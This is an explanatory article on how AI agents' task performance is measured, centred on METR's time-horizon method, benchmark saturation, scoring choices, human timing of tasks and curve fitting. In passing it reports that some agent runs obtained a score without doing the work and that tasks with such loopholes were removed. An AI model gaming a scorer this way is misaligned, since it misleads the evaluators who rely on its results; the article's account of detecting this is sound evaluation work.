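# Measuring how well AI systems complete tasks: time horizons, uneven performance and partial credit

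## What goes into a measure of AI task completion

Researchers measure what an AI system can do by giving it tasks and recording which ones it completes. Early tests of language models mostly asked short questions with known answers. Current systems write and run programs, search the web and operate a computer, so evaluators now also give them tasks that would take a skilled person anything from a few seconds to several days. The results include successes, failures and half-finished attempts. Evaluators have to make several decisions to combine these results into one figure, and two careful evaluators who decide differently can rank the same systems in opposite orders. The figures also matter outside research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that many developers of the most capable models have committed to choosing safeguards according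 to measured capabilities.

### From an instruction to a score

A task is a self-contained piece of work with a stated goal and a way to tell whether the worker reached it. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for scoring them. Many small jobs done in a row do not make one long task. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, makes this distinction on its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complex system is one long task, because each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

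A language model by itself only produces text. To work through a task, it needs software that gives it the instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and stops the attempt when the budget runs out. Evaluators call this software a scaffold or harness, and the model and scaffold together an agent.

The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on it with one scaffold and 62.7% with another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the scaffold behind the higher score let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard one wiped it after every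 move so that models from different companies would compete on equal terms. Any score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when a headline credits only the model.

In munge_data, one of METR's software tasks, the agent must write a Python script that converts data files from one layout to another. It isn't given the conversion rules and has to infer them from example files. METR puts the task's length, meaning the time a skilled human needs, at 56 minutes.

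Like the others in the collection, the task consists of written instructions, starter resources (here the example files) and a scoring function, a program that grades the result. The agent might open the examples, guess at the rules, write a script, run it, compare the output and try again, until it submits something or reaches its limit on time or on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The scoring function then returns a number between 0 and 1. Many tasks allow only 0 or 1. Where a task allows values in between, METR sets a threshold, and an attempt that reaches it counts as a success. For most such tasks, the threshold is the target score that METR also gave to its human testers, according to a revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

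Each attempt at a task is called a run. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so METR made about eight runs per task for the paper and now makes six. An agent that passes five runs out of eight has a success rate of 62.5% on that task. Before METR uses the result, reviewers check suspicious runs and re-score any in which the agent obtained the score without doing the work.

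The task's result then goes into a weighted average over the whole collection. METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so nine variations on a crossword puzzle together weigh as much as three unrelated tasks.

### Why a percentage says little by itself

The simplest measure of performance on a benchmark is the share of tasks solved. FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how this measure can go wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath from original problems by professional mathematicians. Tier 4 is the hardest part. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none.

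When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. henry (2026) reports both figures in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and adds that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Between those two results, Epoch AI reported scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

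The first and last scores in that climb come from different tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in June 2026 and removed seven more. Of the remaining 43, two are public and 41 count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 right answers out of 41. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that Epoch adjusted scores it had already published because one problem had a faulty grader and another was misstated.

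The corrections cannot explain away the rise in scores, though. The best system of July 2025 scored 5%, which is two or three problems. Even if all of those were among the 31 problems that Epoch never had to correct, that system would have solved only about one in ten of the 31, while Astra missed at most one.

What the percentage means is harder to settle, because it depends on which problems are in the set. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 25% on the 28 problems to which OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access, and 55% on the 20 that Epoch keeps to itself. (If OpenAI had trained its models on its share, one would expect the gap to run the other way. With so few problems, chance may account for much of it.)

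The choice of problems can greatly change a model's score. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom had picked from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, so 97.6% and 3% are both correct scores for the same model on hard mathematics.

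Benchmark designers often choose tasks because current models fail them. Kwa and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from which its creators removed those that the best models of the day could answer. A low score at launch is therefore partly a result of this filtering.

Scores on separate benchmarks also have no common unit. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, compares Humanity's Last Exam with MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. The leading model scored 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam in April 2026, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU the year before. Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder, but we can't work out from the two percentages how much harder it is, or how far apart the two models are.

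MMLU also shows how a benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the best systems solve nearly everything and the test no longer separates them. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. From 2024, the leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, close enough that the differences could be noise. Errors in about 6.5% of the questions put the practical ceiling near 93%. FrontierMath Tier 4 is saturated as well, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the word "saturates" for the company's own result. A later model can improve on 40 out of 41 by only one problem, however much better it is. Scores also bunch together near zero early in a benchmark's life, when almost every task is too hard for the systems being tested.

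### The choices behind every measure

Measuring how well an agent completes tasks requires deciding which tasks to include, how to scale their difficulty, what counts as success, how to summarise repeated runs and how to combine domains. Even reporting a plain percentage involves these choices, but most are made by default, usually by giving every task equal weight.

By default, a plain percentage doesn't account for difficulty, so a three-second task and an eight-hour task are worth one point each. An evaluator can instead scale tasks by the time they take humans, as METR does, or estimate their difficulty from which AI systems solve them.

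Even in software, where a computer can run the tests, evaluators may still have to decide what counts as success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in which an agent must fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. Two tests check that the system now rejects an empty password and a missing one. An evaluator could stop there, but the example also checks that the security log records the blocked attempt, scans the code for errors, and uses a language model to grade the code's quality against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The evaluator must then either require every check to pass or add up weighted scores and set a cut-off.

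Strict scoring can also mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer.

For repeated runs, Anthropic describes two summaries that pull apart as the number of runs grows. One, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds; the other, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If p is the chance of success on a single run and the runs are independent, then

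pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds on 75% of runs has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one good solution is enough, and pass^k where users expect the agent to work every time.

Combining domains into one score can change which model ranks first. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm with its own composite index, had the same two models tied on 9 September.

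An invented example shows how much such choices can affect a measure. Agents A and B each attempt six tasks four times. Four of the tasks are in software and two are in office work.

| Task | Domain | Human time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a settings file | Software | 10 minutes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Convert a data file | Software | 1 hour | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Speed up a slow program | Software | 4 hours | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
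| Rewrite a program in another language | Software | 8 hours | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Check invoices against a contract | Office | 30 minutes | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Draft a budget from notes | Office | 2 hours | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Six ways of summarising these results give the following scores.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, every task equal | 62.5% | 58.3% |
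| The same, without the eight-hour task | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Average success rate, each domain worth half | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| Average success rate, tasks weighted by human time | 55.3% | 17.0% |
| Share of tasks solved on at least one run | 100% | 66.7% |
| Share of tasks solved on all four runs | 16.7% | 50.0% |

A software firm whose engineers check everything an agent produces has good reason to weight tasks by the hours they would save and to average over runs. By that measure, A leads by 55% to 17%. A company that wants an agent to handle routine work unattended, in both the software department and the office, would sensibly give each domain half the weight and count only the tasks that the agent completes on every run. B then leads by 50% to 12.5%. Leaving out the eight-hour task is enough by itself to reverse the order.

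### METR's proposal

In March 2025, METR proposed a different kind of summary, the time horizon. Benchmarks were saturating faster and faster, and they had no common unit, so nobody could put GPT-2, from 2019, and a 2025 model on one scale. METR ordered tasks by how long they take skilled people. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve puts its chance of success at 50%.

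On that scale, GPT-2 scores two seconds and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scores about 110 minutes. A length of time is easier to picture than the arbitrary percentage it replaces, and it lets one chart cover six years of models. But the new unit only settles how to express difficulty. METR still had to choose the tasks (170 in the paper, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity), reduce every attempt to pass or fail, average over the runs and decide how much weight to give each family of tasks.

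Time horizon estimates also become less certain as an agent begins to solve the longest tasks in the collection, because too few failures remain to show where its limit lies. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval that Timothy Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged collection as nearly saturated, and from May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than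 anything in the original collection.

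## Human working time as a scale of task difficulty

A time horizon is a length of human working time, so METR needs to know how long each task in its collection takes a person. It gets most of these times by paying people to do the tasks and timing them. The approach is based on an observation by Kwa and colleagues that agents seem to have more trouble with stringing together many actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. If that is right, tasks that take people longer should usually be harder for agents too.

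### Where the tasks come from

The original 170 tasks came from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 of them, in 46 families, from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, take about a minute. In a nine-minute task, the worker finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, the worker rewrites parts of a program that tests trading strategies to run on a graphics chip, to try to make it 30 times faster. The longest takes 30 hours.

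GPT-3 fails all of these, so METR wrote 66 much shorter tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), to measure early models. Each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password or completing one word of code. METR wrote the tasks before seeing how any model performed, and dropped five of the original 71 because more than one human tester had failed them. Most SWAA tasks take under 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take over four minutes. Few tasks fall in between, so horizons in that range are hard to measure.

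The remaining seven tasks are machine learning research problems from the RE-Bench collection. In one, the worker receives a language model with a scrambled table of word representations and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

### How METR times people

For HCAST, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents and generally had the same instructions and tools. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others.

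On RE-Bench, METR fixed the working time instead of the goal. Testers had eight hours to get the best score they could, so every task counts as eight hours long. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These testers could use AI tools, which may have raised the score an agent has to match.

METR employees did the SWAA tasks, three or four times each, in a custom web application. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much when the task itself takes two seconds. In the application, timing starts once the employee has read the general instructions and stops when they answer.

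The same overhead affects the shorter HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore involve between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes of actual work.

### Turning several attempts into one length

People typically make about four attempts at each task, according to the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR keeps the successful ones and takes the geometric mean of their times. That is, it multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root:

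t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n).

If three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean of their times is about two and a half hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 40 minutes. The geometric mean suits data in which someone twice as slow as usual is about as common as someone twice as fast, and human times on these tasks roughly follow that pattern. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average.

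Leaving out failed attempts is more contentious, because only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR left them out because it had too few attempts to work out how each task's success rate rises with the time people spend on it. It also wanted to exclude failures that have no counterpart in a model, such as a tester getting bored, being interrupted or lacking the right expertise.

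Averaging only the successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose that two people finish a task in three and five hours, and two others give up after six. METR would record a length of about 3.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the two who gave up would have finished eventually, they would have needed more than six hours each, and the geometric mean of all four times would be above 4.8 hours. An agent that solves the task then gets credit for a shorter task than the one it completed. The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the testers succeed.

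METR also calculated a time horizon for the testers, as if they were a model. It was around one and a half hours, although they could be paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, because the pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon a difficult task and start another.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that accounting for the failures raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

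### Lengths for tasks that nobody has timed

METR had no usable human time for 21 of the original tasks, so it estimated how long they would take. It based some estimates on quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions, without the strict conditions of a timed attempt. It based others on the measured lengths of similar tasks. The need for such estimates has grown as tasks have become longer.

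In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger collection, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53, including the lengths of 26. Most of the removed and changed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent score without doing the work. The total rose to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, compared with six of the earlier 14. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole collection have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

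Long tasks are expensive to time. METR paid its HCAST testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, as Nathan Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph*. At those rates, having four people spend 40 hours each on one task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, and all four might fail. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, so METR can't save money by joining short tasks together and has to pay someone to work on a long task from beginning to end.

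Estimated task lengths can distort the trend as well as individual results. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, for which engineers had estimated how long each problem would take someone who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates were too low compared with the times METR's contractors took, especially for the easiest problems. That lowers the horizons of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, so progress looks faster. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have caused the difference.

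The change of tasks in January also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most such changes to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

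Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and in February 2026 METR concluded that it had to build much longer ones. The open-ended tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues include one in which a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score it, according to Newsroom America. The lengths of the update's much longer tasks are also estimates, so the top of the scale, where the best models now need measuring, depends increasingly on how long experts think a task would take.

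### How well length predicts success

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues compared the time each task takes humans with the combined success rate of all their models. The success rate fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling of human time, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rate (R² ≈ 0.8).

That relationship is strong partly because the tasks cover such a wide range. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate picking a file name from eight hours of work on graphics chips. Over narrower ranges, the relationship can be much weaker. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, human time is barely related to how hard the tasks are for AI systems.

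Kwa and colleagues looked for features besides task length that predict failure. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are closer to real work. However, success rates rose at a similar pace in the messier and less messy halves.

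A task's difficulty for models also depends on the feedback they get. Two of the hardest tasks for their length require the agent to guess a hidden function while being penalized for every probe. Models struggled to tell whether their solution was right when they had no test to run.

Tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for models, yet different models tend to pass and fail the same ones, with an average correlation of about 0.73. So something besides human working time makes a task hard for AI systems in general, and a scale based only on that time doesn't measure it.

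### Contractors and people who know the code

METR's testers start each task without prior context, whereas someone doing similar work in their own job already knows the code, remembers past bugs and understands what their colleagues want. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

To see how much this context matters, Kwa and colleagues took five issues that METR's staff had to fix in one of their own software projects, and split one in two to make six tasks. They compared the maintainers, who look after the code, with outside contractors on four of the six. Maintainers graded the work from 0 to 1, where 0.75 meant the change was acceptable apart from small blemishes and 0.25 meant it needed minor corrections first.

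| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly five to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and two of them still produced imperfect work. Kwa and colleagues then ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues. The models did worse than expected for tasks of the length measured by the maintainers' times, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. Issue 11, which required simple comments in ten Python files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The models never fully succeeded on it in about 30 runs, which fits the contractor's time better than the maintainer's.

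With so few issues, the exact ratio doesn't mean much, and it is probably smaller for METR's ordinary tasks, which are designed to need little context. The testers' skill also shortens their times, since Kwa and colleagues think their experts are probably much better than the average software engineer. Still, a manager who reads "two-hour horizon" as two hours of an experienced employee's day is likely to overestimate the agent, perhaps by a lot.

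### Witkin's objections to the sample

METR found its HCAST testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, which Witkin considers a basic sampling failure. The 140 testers attempted about four tasks each, and he calculates that METR ended up with completion times from around three successful attempts per task. He argues that times from three people in one social circle can't show how long a task takes software engineers in general.

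The small number of testers is the less serious part of this objection. ErnestScribbler's figures suggest that individual testers' times typically differ from the norm by a factor of about 2.3, so a task length based on three testers would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. That is a large error for one task, but random errors largely cancel out over a hundred or more tasks. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the confidence intervals around models' horizons widened by only 14%.

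Recruiting testers from one circle could bias all the task lengths in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel out. If METR's testers are twice as fast as ordinary engineers on every task, every horizon is half what it would be if ordinary engineers had been timed. The horizons would still double at the same pace, because halving every value leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Witkin's objection therefore weakens the claim that a model can do "two-hour tasks" more than the claim that its horizon is twice that of an earlier model.

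The trend would change if the bias depended on task length. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data cannot rule out. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and the chart would understate how fast horizons are growing.

Witkin also objects that testers on hourly pay earn more by working slowly, but bonuses complicate this. By his account, a successful tester received half their hourly rate for each hour that people took on average, and the fastest also received the full rate for each of those hours. On a task that averages two hours, a tester on $75 an hour who wastes an hour earns an extra $75 but may lose the $150 bonus for being fastest. Kwa and colleagues had the opposite worry, that people would guess quickly or give up early to move on to tasks where they expected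 to earn more. It isn't clear which way the pay distorted the times.

Witkin also objects that models may have seen solutions to some of the tasks in training. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's paper, and 11 of those had public solutions. A model that has memorised a solution can pass an eight-hour task without being able to do eight hours' work, and timing more people would not reveal this.

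Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the METR paper's authors has answered criticism of the methodology and maintains that the central findings hold. ErnestScribbler's results support that view for the doubling time, but less so for the horizons themselves, because an error in human times as large as the usual difference between testers would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

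### First-solve times in security competitions

Evaluators can get human completion times from security competitions without hiring testers. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams search for a hidden string of text, for example by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program, and the organisers log when each team submits it. An evaluator can use the time until the first correct submission as the length of the task.

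A first-solve time differs from METR's times because it belongs to the fastest of many teams, while METR averages over a few individuals working alone. Suppose that solvers' times follow the same log-normal pattern as those of METR's testers and vary as much as theirs seem to, by a factor of about 2.3. The fastest of 100 would then need about an eighth of the typical time, so a challenge first solved in one hour would count as an eight-hour task on a scale like METR's. A first-solve time may also overstate the work involved, because the clock starts when the organisers release the challenge, and the winning team may have spent hours on other problems first. To put both kinds of time on one chart, an evaluator would need to have people do some of the same challenges under METR's conditions.

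## Fitting a time horizon to success rates

METR plots an agent's success rate on each task against the task's length and fits a smooth curve to the points. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

### From runs to a curve

In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) sets out the current calculation. METR fits a separate curve for each agent:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

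Here p is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task, t is the task's length in human working time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon. For a task as long as the horizon, that number is zero and p is one half.

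The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds turns the formula into a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the logarithm of the odds by β, whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. This is a strong assumption, and the data don't always fit it.

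METR knows t for every task, and the agent's runs give S, the share of runs that succeeded. It then looks for the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, which means maximising

Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)].

The sum covers all tasks. The family weight w is 1/√n for a task in a family of n, the same weight METR uses for its averages. METR found that dropping the weighting changes horizons by less than 10%.

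The curve comes from item response models, which psychologists use to estimate both the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Kwa and colleagues instead based each task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, and used the results to estimate the agent's ability.

### A worked example

In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the whole curve of success rate against task length.

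Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and the logarithm is zero. The logarithm of the odds therefore falls by 1.386 over 3.42 doublings, and

β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41 per doubling.

A 16-hour task is 960 minutes long, or 1.73 doublings above the horizon. The logarithm of the odds is then about −0.41 × 1.73 ≈ −0.70, so

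p = 1 / (1 + e^0.70) ≈ 33%.

The same curve gives a 96% chance of success on a one-minute task, 71% on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. It also gives 22% on a 40-hour task, although the longest task in the collection takes 30 hours.

On this curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only a third, so small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had solved 60% of tasks of around five hours instead of 50%, a curve with the same slope would cross the 50% line at 578 minutes, doubling the horizon.

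### How wide the intervals are

METR calculates a confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the existing data. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same for tasks within each family and runs within each task. It recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

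Resampling only the runs would make the intervals much too narrow, because repeated runs on one task tend to turn out the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, an AI system would pass every run or fail every run on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. METR therefore learns much less from running one task eight times than from running eight different tasks.

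In January 2026, METR published horizons for the same models on its original tasks and on the larger collection. The table lists some of these horizons, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original 170 tasks | Larger collection of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
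| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Adding more long tasks reduced the uncertainty most for Opus 4.5. The upper limit of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The Decoder reports that METR had already thought the old upper limit, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data.

Even the narrower intervals overlap for neighbouring models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The order of the models is more certain than the overlap suggests, because all of them attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues explain that a collection that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so they are more confident in the growth of horizons than in any one model's figure.

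The bootstrap accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not for errors in task lengths, the shape of the curve or the software that runs the agents. METR changed that software in January. When it reran the original tasks with the new version, o3's horizon went from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. In a note for METR (2026) that month on the time horizon paper's limitations, one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

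### The March 2026 correction

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code multiplied the sum above by 10, subtracted β², and chose the curve with the highest result. Subtracting β² penalises steep curves, a technique called regularisation. It has the same effect as starting with a prior belief that β is close to zero, meaning that task length hardly matters, and then updating that belief with the data.

The penalty made every curve a little too flat. Most tasks in the collection are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly determine the left-hand part of its curve. A flatter curve through that part crosses 50% further to the right, which raises the 50% horizon. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so flattening moves the crossing to the left and lowers the 50% horizon. The penalty also lowered the 80% horizons of almost all models. Removing it cut the 50% horizons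 of recent models by up to 20%.

The December figures for Opus 4.5 come from the old code, which mistakenly pulled the slopes towards zero, so its true slope is probably somewhat steeper than 0.41. When METR tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead, stronger pulling made the curves better at predicting unseen results, and they did best when all models shared a single slope.

### The shape of the curve

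The easiest tasks have a large influence on the horizon. As tasks get shorter, a logistic curve approaches 100%, but real agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A failed run subtracts 0.69 from the sum that METR maximises if the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, but 6.9 if it predicts 99.9%. A flatter curve reduces this penalty, but it makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short.

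METR tested this by pretending that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This better record on easy tasks lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, but almost doubled its 80% horizon to over two hours. Only Opus 4.6 showed such a large drop in its 50% horizon, probably because that horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the collection.

METR also tried 11 other ways of drawing the curve. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or a simple rolling average over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two.

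To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining families and checked how well it predicted the results for the omitted family. The logistic curve with one slope for all models made the best predictions. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over eight hours.

Nguyen and Fithian let this shared-slope curve bend, so that doubling a task's length could matter more at some lengths than at others. The new curve predicted unseen results better on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where task length is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of their estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, so the choice of curve affects those estimates more than the intervals suggest.

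### Running out of long tasks

Opus 4.6 failed too few of the longest tasks to set a firm upper limit on its time horizon, so the interval runs from five to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The collection has so few long tasks that a handful of results can shift the estimate by hours. About 15% of the collection is public, including all five of its remaining RE-Bench research problems. Removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.5's success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, while Opus 4.6's ranged from 86% to 100%.

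Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the published problems, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Training on them would otherwise be an obvious explanation for the drop. METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation problems generally, and suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Another problem is that task lengths are measured imprecisely. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the largest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, so the tasks METR lists as longest are probably shorter than listed, and an agent that solves them gets too much credit.

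METR estimated the effect in two ways. It first treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. It then added artificial noise to the task lengths, recorded how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated backwards to a data set with no noise. That lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third. The second method is rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others.

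The table shows where these choices put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | a little over 8 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

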